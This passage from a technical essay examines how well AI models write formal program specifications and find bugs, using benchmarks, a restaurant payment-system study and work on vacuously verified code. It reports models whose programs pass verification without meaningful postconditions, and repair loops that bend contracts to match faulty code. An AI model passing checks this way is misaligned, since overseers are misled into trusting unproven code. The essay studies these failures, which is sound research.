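| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 0 | 2 confirmed, out of 13 the model found by reading the code |

In an informal correctness proof, the model writes an argument that the code is correct rather than a machine-checkable proof. A gap in the argument may reveal a bug. Symbolic execution runs a program with variables in place of concrete inputs and solves for values that lead to a fault.

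For informal proofs, the model missed 13 bugs blind and found all of them when told the invariant. This difference is very unlikely to be chance. If the information had made no difference and the bugs were independent, a result this one-sided would have a probability of about 1 in 8,000, the same as 13 heads in a row. But with only 21 bugs, each one changes the detection rate by nearly five percentage points, and the difference between 8 and 11 in the blind trials could easily be luck. The bugs also come from only four projects, all databases or libraries for well-known formats. A refund service's rule is probably harder to guess from the code, because there is no public documentation and the rule may be peculiar to one shop.

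The model may also have known some of the bugs from its training data. The researchers asked nine models about the bugs without showing them any code. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed later. In the blind code reviews, the best model, Mythos 5.2, found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised and ten of the other twelve. Recall may explain the difference, or the nine may be harder to find.

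Memorization probably makes the missing invariant look less important than it is. A model that has memorized a bug can find it without the invariant, which raises the blind score. Supplying the invariant could also help the model retrieve a memorized bug, but the informed scores were already close to the maximum.

Supplying an invariant also narrows the model's search, which biases the result in the other direction. This bias seems to me the more serious one to leave unstated. SQLite has to maintain a huge number of invariants, and the researchers supplied the one that the code was known to violate. A team that specified its program in advance would have a list of hundreds, nearly all of which the code satisfies. Finding all 21 bugs therefore overstates how much a specification would help a reviewer. A fairer comparison would hide the violated invariant among many that hold. Since agents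 are cheap, a team could also assign one to each invariant, which would recover much of the advantage but cost more and produce more false alarms.

The researchers also had the fixed version as a reference implementation when scoring, so they could tell which of a thousand inputs revealed the fault. In an ordinary project, somebody reviewing a new program has only the faulty version, and has to know the rule to see that an output breaks it.

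Newer models find far more bugs than older ones, even without being told the rules. In blind code reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found fifteen. The benchmark runs also turned up 316 other bugs in the old versions of these projects, 127 of which the maintainers apparently hadn't known about. An AI judge confirmed these findings, so some may be wrong.

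In a separate round of tests on current software, the model used informal proofs to find several dozen faults in the Rust compiler and more than 100 in the part of Linux that checks whether small programs, called eBPF programs, can safely run in the kernel. In one case, the compiler accepted code written entirely in safe Rust that could read memory after its release, an error that Bun's developers had moved to Rust to avoid. Both tools are meant to enforce generic safety properties, so the model had a good approximation of the rule before it read any code.

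## Can AI systems write the missing specifications?

Lahiri's example of an ambiguous request, to remove duplicates from a list of integers, is simple enough to formalise. Let `xs` be the input, `ys` the output, and `count(v, xs)` the number of times the integer `v` occurs in `xs`. A user who wants to keep one copy of each number needs this postcondition:

> For every integer `v`, `count(v, ys)` is 1 if `count(v, xs)` ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.

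A user who wants to drop every repeated number needs this one:

> For every integer `v`, `count(v, ys)` is 1 if `count(v, xs)` = 1, and 0 otherwise.

The two postconditions differ in a single symbol. A current language model should have no trouble writing either one, but it can't tell from the request which one the user wants. Both also leave the output order open, so a program that keeps one copy of each number could return 4, 3, 2, 1 for the input 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. If the order matters, somebody has to decide whether the remaining 2 belongs before or after the 3.

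A model that writes a specification from the request alone has to guess what the user meant. If it has only a program that keeps one copy, it will probably write the postcondition for keeping one copy, even if the programmer misunderstood the user. If it has both, it could in principle notice a conflict between them, but here there is none, because the request fits either program.

### Working from prose

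Two benchmarks from 2025, VERINA and CLEVER, test whether AI models can write formal specifications for short programming problems in Lean. In VERINA, a model reads a description of what a routine should do and writes a precondition and a postcondition. The benchmark uses proofs and tests to compare these with a reference specification. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, wrote a sound and complete specification for 52.3% of VERINA's 189 problems, with one attempt at each.

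CLEVER is much stricter. The model has to prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden reference, then write a program and prove it correct. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 0.621% for the whole task, or one problem out of 161. This rate is a poor measure of specification quality, since a model can write a perfect specification and then fail at a proof.

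Models have improved since then. *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on VERINA, where it scored 68.78%, and then made the benchmark harder. The researchers had a model write faulty programs that exploit weaknesses in generated specifications, and added these programs' wrong outputs to the tests. This raised the average number of wrong outputs per problem from about 13 to over 1,100. They also added many more valid and invalid inputs. GPT-5.5's score fell to 44.44%, or 46 fewer problems. Some drop was to be expected, because the new tests target mistakes that models tend to make, but a specification that accepts a wrong output is incomplete however that output was found.

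Newer models usually get the notation right. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on both benchmarks in four different set-ups. Lean accepted its specifications as well-formed for 85 to 96% of the VERINA problems and 69 to 90% of the CLEVER problems. A well-formed specification can still describe the wrong behaviour, and they did not test for that on CLEVER, so these figures can't replace the 0.621%.

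The reference specifications also contain mistakes. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports problems with 16 of VERINA's 189 specifications and 18 of CLEVER's 161, so a model may occasionally lose marks for a correct answer. Careful researchers thus got roughly one specification in ten wrong, even on short exercises.

VERINA leaves out most of the difficulty of specifying an ambiguous request like "remove duplicates". Ye and colleagues found that some of the original problem descriptions were too short and ambiguous to write a specification from, so they rewrote them by hand, to a median length of 110 words. A fair test required this, because otherwise two different specifications could both be right. But the scores therefore measure how well a model translates a complete description, and few users write one that careful and long for a small routine.

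Models also make mistakes when the description is complete. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests specifications for Rust programs, lists three kinds of mistake. Some specifications omit conditions that the input must satisfy, some reject correct outputs, and some accept wrong ones, such as a rectangle that isn't the best possible. The last kind leaves out part of the request, as "the output is ordered" does when used as a specification of sorting.

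Specifying the design of a whole system from prose appears to be harder still. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested each of 25 downloadable models on 26 specifications with four prompting strategies. Only one strategy produced any specifications that passed the model checker, in 56 of 650 attempts (8.6%). The other three failed on errors such as missing modules, so their zero scores may reflect how the files were set up more than whether the models understood the designs. The strongest commercial models might also do much better.

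Partial specifications can be useful even so. Lahiri reports that postconditions generated by models caught about one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. A team that has no postconditions would gain something from this with very little effort. The main risk is false alarms, because somebody has to investigate every correct result that a bad postcondition rejects.

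### Working from code

Most companies have far more code than written requirements, so they may want a model to infer the specification from the code. A specification inferred this way can describe the program accurately and still turn its faults into requirements. Suppose the refund service pays every customer one cent too little. A model given only the code writes a postcondition requiring the refund to equal the price minus one cent, and the verifier proves that the program satisfies it.

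Code contains what the program does, and only hints at what somebody wanted it to do. Many tools for writing specifications make this problem worse, because they work roughly as follows:

1. The model proposes a contract for the code.
2. A verifier tries to prove that the code meets the contract.
3. If the proof fails, the model revises the contract, and the tool repeats the second step until a proof succeeds.

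This works well if the code is correct, since a failed proof then usually means the contract or an annotation needs repair. But if the code is faulty, the proof fails even when the contract is right, and the tool keeps revising the contract until it matches the faulty behavior.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a programming contest. A rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each higher order adds all the cells that share a side with the previous rhombus. The task is to count the cells in a rhombus of order n, and one correct program simply returns 2n(n − 1) + 1.

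Given only this program, GPT-5.5 wrote the postcondition that the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1, and the verifier proved it immediately. The postcondition repeats the program's own formula and doesn't mention rhombuses. If the programmer had typed n + 1 instead of n − 1, the same approach would presumably have produced a wrong postcondition that was just as easy to prove. The program would then return 13 for a rhombus of order 2, which has 5 cells.

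When GPT-5.5 received the problem statement as well, it defined the count step by step, starting from 1 and adding 4(n − 1) cells to get from order n − 1 to order n. This is a better specification because a reader can compare it with the description of a rhombus. But the verifier couldn't prove that the program meets it, since the proof needs induction. A benchmark that counts successful proofs would score the copied formula higher.

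Wang and colleagues' overall results on 500 correct programs fit this example. Three models wrote contracts that the verifier could prove in 22.7% of attempts when given only the code, 18.5% when given the code and the problem statement, and 9.3% when given the problem statement and only the first line of the routine, which names its inputs. Contracts written from code may be easier to prove, so the higher success rates don't show that they are better specifications.

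Other researchers avoid this problem by comparing the inferred contracts with reference specifications. On one such benchmark, GPT-5 wrote complete specifications for 45.1% of programs with an older tool, SpecGen, and for 65.9% with the newer tool described in *Path2Spec* (2026). A company that has only the code can't make this comparison, because it has no reference specifications.

### When the model writes the textbook version

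A model doesn't always copy the code, because it has also learned how such programs usually work. SysMoBench is a benchmark that tests whether a model can specify a real system from its source code. It records the steps the running system takes, then checks whether the model's specification gets the same result from the same starting state at each step. Its designers had asked a leading model to specify the version of Raft used in etcd, a distributed database. Raft is a protocol that lets several servers agree on a shared log. The model more or less reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper.

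A textbook specification may be better for finding bugs than one copied from the code, because it can reveal where the code departs from the textbook by mistake. However, it also flags deliberate departures, so someone has to determine which ones are mistakes.

In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, Dubray (2026) had four Claude models write specifications for SysMoBench in JavaScript, in which they are much more proficient than in TLA+. One task was a lock that prevents two threads of a program from using the same data at once. All four specifications passed the checks for syntax and for general rules, such as the rule that two threads never hold the lock at the same time. But in a replay of 28 recorded steps, they matched 89%, 50%, 50% and 21% of the steps, and a specification in which nothing ever happens would also score 21%. The specification by Claude Fable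 5, the most capable of the four models, never released the lock during the replay. This doesn't break the rule about two threads, because no other thread can take a lock that is never released.

When Dubray asked for a simpler format, all 40 specifications of this lock and of a small lock service passed every check. The format wasn't enough for larger systems such as etcd's Raft, where none of 20 specifications passed every check at the first attempt, mostly because the models got the rule for granting votes wrong. Dubray then showed each model which steps and rules its specification had failed, and after one revision 6 of the 20 passed. In three of five cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6's revision broke much of what had worked before, which a team that rechecked only the listed failures would have missed.

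### A restaurant's payment system

Most of the programs in these experiments are short exercises, but in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) tested seven models on a payment system that handles real cards every day at a Thai restaurant in Kirkland, Washington. He owns the restaurant and built the system, with Claude models writing the payment code.

The software has to keep the till, the card terminal and the payment processor in agreement, for instance when a customer taps a card just as a waiter cancels the payment. The models received about 3,000 lines of source code and wrote specifications of the steps a payment can go through. Dubray checked these against 101 steps recorded while the code ran with an emulator in place of the payment processor. In the simplest format, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 matched every step in all five of their attempts.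 Sonnet 4.6 averaged 99.4% and Haiku 4.5 95.8%.

By this measure, the best models can already write the missing specification for a small piece of production software. But an audit of the code found seven gaps in how it handled failures. In two of the recorded runs, the system accepted $16.80 for a $21.80 order and marked the order as paid. A specification that matches every recorded step has to allow this underpayment. After Dubray's agents wrote a patch that corrected the faults, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 wrote ten new specifications from the patched code, and these matched all 99 steps of a new recording. Both times, the specifications described what the code did, so they would be a good guide for rewriting the system but could not have revealed the underpayments.

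The audit found the faults by checking the system against general rules, for example that no charge may get lost and that a cancelled payment must not go through unrecorded. These rules came from the code's comments and safeguards, which are evidence of what the programmer wanted even where the code fails to achieve it. A model that reads code this way can recover part of the intended specification, but only rules the programmer thought of.

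This audit missed one misunderstanding. The code expected the payment processor to report duplicate requests in a format the processor doesn't use. The emulator used the same wrong format, so the code passed every test. A single request to the processor's own test system exposed the mistake. A specification inferred from the code would have contained the same false assumption, like the refund service's assumption that the bank remembers refund numbers.

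Dubray also invented the programming pattern he tests, and Claude models carried out the audit, so the study is far from independent. But he reports several results that reflect badly on his own work, including the faults in his restaurant's software. The study covers one system with one narrow task, and a company with millions of lines of older code might get very different results.

### Working from prose and code together

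Giving a model both the requirement and the code should help, because it can take the intention from the requirement and the technical details from the code. Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 contest problems. Of the programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Each model received the problem statement and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a contract. A verifier then tried to prove that the program met the contract. With a good contract, the proof should succeed for a correct program and fail for an incorrect one.

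| Model | Correct programs that passed (of 500) | Wrong programs that passed (of 903) | Wrong programs that passed because the contract followed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 36 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 48 |

The models were given the problem statement, but more than half of the wrong programs that passed did so because their contracts described the faulty behaviour. The rest passed because their contracts were too weak to rule it out.

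If half of a team's programs were wrong, about 13% of those that pass GPT-5.5's contracts would be wrong, compared with about 39% of those that pass GPT-5.4-mini's. A failure is even less informative, because three quarters of the correct programs also fail GPT-5.5's contracts.

Incorrect programs usually failed, but often because the contract was flawed. Only about a quarter of incorrect programs received a contract that was well-formed and matched the requirement. The share was similar for all three models, so GPT-5.5's greater skill with the notation made little difference.

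One quarter is probably an underestimate. The automatic procedure that sorted the contracts couldn't classify many of GPT-5.5's more complicated ones. In a sample of 50, human reviewers judged 15 of GPT-5.5's contracts to be faithful, while the procedure counted 7. The researchers also turned off the models' thinking mode, which would probably have helped here. But contest problems are more precisely worded than most business requirements, so the models might do worse on something like a shop's refund policy.

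Having models write down the requirement before they see the code made little difference when Wang and colleagues tried it with contracts. The same idea had worked for tests, where models found more faults if they hadn't seen the faulty program. With contracts, the number of wrong programs with a faithful contract rose from 676 to 680 across the three models, out of 2,709 attempts. Adding rounds of repair, with a second model judging whether to continue, raised the number to 799. GPT-5.5 gained nothing from the repairs, and its count went from 256 to 251, a difference that could be chance.

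They also compared the contracts with HoarePrompt, a method in which a model reasons in prose about the state of the program after each step and then accepts or rejects the program. Using this method on 557 of the programs, GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the wrong ones. Informal reasoning therefore currently works better than a proof against a generated contract for judging whether a short program meets its requirement. Neither informal reasoning nor a proof against a contract copied from faulty code guarantees that the program meets its requirement.

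### Scores that depend on the prover

Yang and colleagues also gave models both sources, but the code was always correct. Six models wrote specifications for the proof assistant Rocq, covering the 164 short problems in HumanEval, a popular coding benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro Preview graded each specification by trying to prove that the specification accepts known correct outputs, then looking for wrong outputs that it also accepts.

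The scores ranged from 1.22% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.05% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Experts also wrote a specification for each problem by hand, and even of these, only 30.49% passed the part of the test that checks correct outputs. Presumably far more of them are correct, so most of their failures must come from the prover. On the same part of the test, Gemini's specifications did almost as well as the experts'.

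Some of the failures do come from the models. Only 78% of Gemini's specifications and 8% of DeepSeek's were valid Rocq. Yang and colleagues conclude that, on simple problems, models mostly fail by writing invalid Rocq rather than by misunderstanding what the program should do. This need not conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that models follow faulty code. Yang and colleagues' test could not detect that habit, because a model that copies a correct program will get the right specification.

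### Training models on faulty programs

Training might reduce this habit. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) works with assertions placed inside a program rather than a contract for the whole program. Suppose a program has to sort time slots by starting time before it merges the ones that overlap. An assertion between the two steps can check that the slots are in this order. If a programmer has sorted them by finishing time instead, the assertion fails before the program produces a wrong answer.

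Researchers tested three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, on 150 contest problems with correct solutions. Without extra training, the largest version's assertions scored 0.63 for holding on correct runs but only 0.26 for catching faults the researchers had deliberately introduced. Models often write assertions that are true but useless, such as a check that a list has at least zero entries.

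Le-Anh and colleagues had a stronger model write assertions and revise them until they held in every test run of the correct program that reached them and caught at least 90% of the relevant faults. They then trained Qwen on these assertions, and the largest version's scores rose to 0.81 and 0.68.

The training examples also included faulty programs, each paired with the assertions for the correct version, to teach the model to write assertions that the code in front of it violates. The models in Wang and colleagues' experiment often failed to do this. The scores above come from correct programs, so they don't show whether the training worked. In a separate test, the models used their assertions to help judge whether programs were correct. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the middle-sized version improved from 0.28 to 0.38. This suggests a real but modest benefit, at least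 for models that are small and old by current standards.

### Asking the user

No amount of training tells a model which meaning of "remove duplicates" the user had in mind. The user can answer that question in a few seconds if somebody asks it clearly. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, does this with tests:

1. A model writes several candidate programs for the request, along with some tests.
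2. The system looks for a test on which the candidates disagree. For the input 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, some return 1, 2, 3, 4 and others return 1, 3, 4.
3. It shows the user one of these results and asks whether it is right.
4. It discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, and continues with the next disagreement.

In one study, 15 developers judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it. The sample is small, but the improvement is large and plausible, because judging whether an output such as 1, 3, 4 is right takes much less effort than reading a program and working out what it will do.

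The method also requires few answers from the user. If each answer eliminates half of the remaining candidates, ten are enough to choose among about a thousand. But the method only reveals choices on which the candidates differ. If every candidate keeps one copy of each number, they all agree on the test, and the user never learns that there was a choice. Programs written by the same model are especially likely to share an assumption like this.

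An accepted test also confirms the program's behavior on only one input. After the user has approved 1, 2, 3, 4, a program could still do something strange with negative numbers. One could reduce this problem by having the user's answers choose between formal specifications instead of programs. If a model writes both postconditions from the beginning of this section, a tool can search for an output that one accepts and the other rejects, and show it to the user. The user still judges a concrete example, but the answer now selects a rule for all lists. Showing the user 4, 3, 2, 1 would also reveal that both postconditions fail to specify the order. The user never has to read a formula, but any flaw that the examples don't reveal will remain in the specification.

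The user also has to know the answer. The refund service's managers can say at once whether €80 in refunds on a €50 order is acceptable. But if a tool shows them a customer with a third missing parcel, they may disagree with each other, or change their minds when they see the next case.

Sometimes nobody thinks to ask about a requirement. An early draft of the patch for Dubray's restaurant refunded partial payments automatically, which seems sensible because the restaurant shouldn't keep that money. But the till has no separate permissions for each employee, so automatic refunds would have let every employee issue them. Dubray, the owner, wanted refunds to require the payment processor's own login. Nothing in the code expressed this rule, and the model checker could not have found it. Dubray supplied it himself, and the final patch leaves all refunds to a person.

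## How can a specification be checked, and what happens when it is wrong?

Without Dubray's rule about refunds, the first draft of the patch could have passed every check against the other rules. A proof can be valid even if the specification leaves out something the users need.

If a specification is unsound (too strict), the proof of a correct program fails and somebody has to find out why. An incomplete (too weak) specification makes the proof easier, so nobody gets a warning. Specifications that have passed a verifier are therefore more likely to be too weak than too strict, unless the program contains the same mistake.

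Unlike a stricter postcondition, a stricter precondition leaves less to prove. In the extreme case, no state satisfies the precondition, so there are no runs to check and the triple {false} C {Q} holds for every program C and every postcondition Q.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an AI model produced a statement of this kind. A benchmark called FaithformBench contains the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model's formal version made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable.

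Tolmach and Klaus also warn about proofs that apply only to an AI system's translation of a program. If the system translates TypeScript code into Lean and proves something about the Lean version, a translation mistake can make the proof irrelevant to the original. One AI-written specification of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers, kept outdated votes, whereas the real code overwrites the old vote with the new one. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating by fixed rules, or at least running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results.

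They work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, so they have an interest in finding AI-written proofs inadequate. But their examples come from published benchmarks, and they agree that the method finds real bugs. The head of Claude Code, for instance, reported 16 proposed fixes from a couple of short prompts.

### Three questions about a verified program

Researchers often report a single figure for verified code, the share of programs that the verifier accepted. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that this mixes up three questions:

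1. Does the verifier accept the program?
2. Does the proof refer to the specification?
3. Does the specification match the request?

Their example is a routine that returns the maximum of a list. Suppose that the specification defines a condition named `MaxCorrect`, and that an AI system writes this routine:

```
maximum(nums):
    ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
    return 0
```

The line that starts with `ensures` is the postcondition. If the system leaves it out, the verifier accepts the routine however good `MaxCorrect` is, because nothing requires the routine to satisfy `MaxCorrect`. If the line is there but `MaxCorrect` only requires the result to be at least 0, the verifier accepts a routine that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. A correct `MaxCorrect` would require that the result occur in the list and that no entry be larger.

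The weak version is also unsound. For the list −3, −5, it rejects the right answer, −3. The proof does not reveal this error, because the routine never returns a negative number.

To measure the gap between the first two questions, Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt an existing system in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. They gave the model, Claude Opus 4.7, ten attempts at each short coding problem in three collections.

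| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that the verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to a named condition in the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had proved generic properties of these programs, such as termination, but nothing about their results.

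The original system's prompt contains an example routine without a postcondition, followed by some expected results that Dafny checks only when the program runs, and the model copied this pattern. Vempaty and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to the metric, not to the model or the system. The programs were mostly good, since 92.6% of the attempts on HumanEval passed its tests. But it would be badly mistaken to read "99.1% verified" as "99.1% proved correct".

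The 1.9% figure is also imperfect because the check only looks for a name. It rejects a good postcondition if the model wrote it directly in the routine, and it accepts a reference to a condition that is always true. The share of programs with a meaningful postcondition could be higher than 1.9%, but not higher than 5.3%.

Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, VCG, to count how many fully verified Rust programs failed tests that the system had not seen. VCG counts a component as verified only if its postcondition refers to the specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 programs (11.48%) failed on the MBPP-Rust collection, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed on problems from *VeriContest*, a benchmark of programming-contest tasks.

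A bad specification is the obvious explanation for the failures, but Vempaty and colleagues list other possible causes, including the translation from Dafny to Rust, the code that connects a program to its tests, and the tests themselves. They did not sort the failures by cause.

*VeriContest* (2026) supplies checks that examine the contract directly. One of them, Post2Exe, turns the postcondition into a small program that answers yes or no, then runs it on right outputs, which it should accept, and wrong outputs, which it should reject. Vempaty and colleagues applied the benchmark's full set of checks, including Post2Exe and a comparison of preconditions, to the 1,316 verified programs that had passed the tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed these checks.

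The other 781 programs gave the right answers, but their contracts apparently did not match the benchmark's requirements. A different program could have met the same contract and given wrong answers. Counting failed tests therefore underestimates how often the specification is bad, because it misses weak contracts on programs that happen to be right.

### Faults in systems that experts verified

Human experts make such mistakes too. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which keeps copies of data consistent across several servers.

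| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not require that each request take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Unverified layer between the verified code and the operating system or network | 11 | Verdi assumed that a single read returns a client's whole request |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

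Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. This is good evidence for verification, because the protocols are notoriously hard to get right and the search took more than eight months. In a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs. Those systems are much larger and have far more users, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but all four had at least one such bug.

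A verified program can do more than its specification requires, as IronFleet did. When a client gets no answer, it resends its request, so the server has to recognise the repeat. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't mention it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. If the shop had built its refund service on such a library, a later change could have made it pay refunds twice without breaking any proof.

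IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of consistency did not include this guarantee. They added a comment to the code to clarify this. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug because programs that use such a library generally expect the guarantee. The disagreement is about what the library's users want, which a verifier can't determine.

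The other specification bug was an assertion in one of Chapar's example programs. It should have checked that anyone who sees a post announcing a photo can also see the photo. Instead, it checked the post a second time, so it was always true.

The build tool's bug was more alarming because, when the prover crashed, the tool failed to detect the error message and accepted any program, even one that asserted something false. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries. Engineers can guard against this with little effort by regularly giving the verifier a false claim and checking that verification fails.

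Most of the bugs came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. Chapar, for example, relied on the network never losing or duplicating a message, but used a kind of connection that does both. Of these 11 bugs, 9 could make a server crash or hang.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. For verified code to violate a property that its developers set out to prove, the code must have a bug and the specification or the verifier must have another that hides it. This protection is weaker when one AI system writes both the code and the specification, because a single misunderstanding can cause both bugs.

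### Running the contract on right and wrong outputs

The table shows four of the ways to check a specification for such errors. Its example is the contract of `maximum`, for a shop that wants to know its largest refund this month.

| Check | A flaw it can find | A flaw it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the contract on right and altered outputs | The contract accepts 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 | The contract rejects negative results, but no test has a list of negative numbers |
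| Alter the program | The contract still holds when the routine always returns 0 | The program and the contract both ignore the date of each refund |
| Write a second specification independently | One author forgot to require that the result occur in the list | Both authors thought the shop wanted its largest refund ever |
| Have a person read the contract | A manager notices that it doesn't mention the month | The formula says "if" where it should say "if and only if" |

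Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, turns the idea of running the contract into exact measures. Let T be a set of tests, each pairing an input i with a right output o, and let φ(i, o) mean that this pair satisfies the postcondition φ. The postcondition is sound on T if:

> φ(i, o) holds for every pair (i, o) in T.

To measure completeness, a tool changes each right output in several ways. Let T₁ be the set of pairs with a changed output, and T₂ the pairs in T₁ that the postcondition rejects. Then:

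> completeness of φ on T = |T₂| / |T₁|

Lahiri's main example is a routine that finds the common elements of two lists. GPT-4 wrote a contract with two conditions, that every entry of the result occurs in both lists and that no entry occurs twice. Expert reviewers labelled this contract "strong". For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the right output is 4, 5. Lahiri's tool makes up to five changes to each output, by dropping an entry or inserting a random one. The possible results include these:

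| Output | Every entry in both lists? | No repeats? | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 (right) | Yes | Yes | Accepts |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Accepts |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Accepts |
| 4, 5, 9 | No | Yes | Rejects |
| 2, 4, 5 | No | Yes | Rejects |
| 4, 8, 5 | No | Yes | Rejects |

The contract accepts the right output, so it is sound on this test. It rejects three of the five altered outputs, so its completeness is 3/5 = 0.6, matching the score Lahiri reports. The contract doesn't require the result to include all the common elements, so even the empty list satisfies it, as Lahiri points out in his later paper. Requiring that a number occur in the result if and only if it occurs in both lists corrects this. The corrected contract rejects all five altered outputs, so its completeness is 1.

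The score depends heavily on how the tool alters the outputs. The original contract would score 1 if the tool only inserted entries and 0 if it only dropped them. A high score therefore means little unless the altered outputs resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make.

Lahiri's tool could handle 64 of the 153 Dafny specifications he wanted to test. Its scores mostly agreed with the reviewers' labels, but it found two more contracts that the reviewers had wrongly called strong. One was for a program that computes the largest difference between any two entries of a list. It required only that no difference exceed the result, so a program could satisfy it by always returning a huge number. The tool also rejected some sound contracts because the tests were wrong, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25.

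Another difficulty is that an altered output may still be right. The order of common elements doesn't matter, so a contract that accepts 5, 4 as well as 4, 5 is not too weak. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), 61 extra problems in that benchmark have no test suites, and each needs a specially written judge for its outputs.

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a way to find weak contracts in Dafny without altering outputs. A programmer writes a test that calls the routine and states the expected result, then has Dafny prove the test instead of running it. Dafny's proof can use only the routine's contract, so it can't prove that the maximum of 5, 3, 7 is 7 if the contract requires only that the result be at least 0. This method also raises false alarms. For example, Dafny can't prove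 that the output is exactly 4, 5 from the corrected contract for common elements, because that contract also allows 5, 4.

### Altering the program

Mutation testing works for contracts as well as for tests. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) describes a tool that alters a Dafny program and tries to verify each altered version. If a faulty version still passes, the specification may be too weak.

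The specification may also be fine, because some changes to the program don't affect its results. Suppose `maximum` goes through the list and replaces its current candidate whenever the next entry is larger. If the tool changes "larger" to "larger or equal", the routine returns the same results, so verification should still succeed. Somebody has to look at such cases and dismiss them.

Fonseca and colleagues built a similar tool to see whether it would have found the omission in IronFleet. It did, but slowly, even though they had told it which functions to change. Depending on the part of the code, it needed an average of 18, 377 or 8,015 attempts to find a change that stopped the code recognizing repeated requests but still passed verification.

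*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tests a specification by running automatic sanity checks, altering the specification itself, and having developers write small proofs that serve as test cases for it. It was tried on 14 specifications, six of them from real verified systems, and it found ten bugs in those six. Such bugs are evidently common even in systems whose developers took verification seriously.

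All these ways of altering the program compare the specification with existing code. They can reveal that the code does something the specification doesn't require, as in IronFleet, but not that both are missing a requirement, such as Dubray's rule about who may issue refunds.

### Writing a second specification

A second author working from the same request may think of a requirement the first forgot. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tested this with AI models on 96 documents describing who may take part in a clinical trial. One model wrote the numerical criteria as a formal condition. Another read the same text and wrote a routine that decides whether a patient is eligible. Maji then used Dafny to try to prove that the two always agree.

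When GPT-4.1-mini did both jobs, the proof succeeded for 59.3% of the 91 usable documents. In 26.4%, the two versions had contradictory thresholds, and in 14.3%, one version left out something the other included. The strongest pair of models, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, agreed on only 34.4%.

These figures probably exaggerate how much the models' readings differ. Maji told the first model to follow the wording literally and the second to infer thresholds that the text only implied, so some disagreement was built into the experiment. He also had no reference answers, so the results don't show which version was right or how often both were wrong.

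A disagreement between two specifications is still useful, because it shows people where to look. If the 30 days start at the order in one specification of the refund service and at the delivery in the other, the managers learn that they have to choose. Agreement is weaker evidence, since two authors can make the same mistake, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

Agreement is even weaker evidence when the two models don't work independently. In an earlier version of the experiment, Maji gave both models the same list of facts, already extracted from the text. The proofs then succeeded for 50 of 52 documents, and the verifier rejected every deliberately altered version. But any mistake in the list would have ended up in what both models wrote. In another case, the second model wrote a routine that called the first model's condition instead of working out the criteria itself, so the proof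 was trivial.

### Is a specification easier to read than the code?

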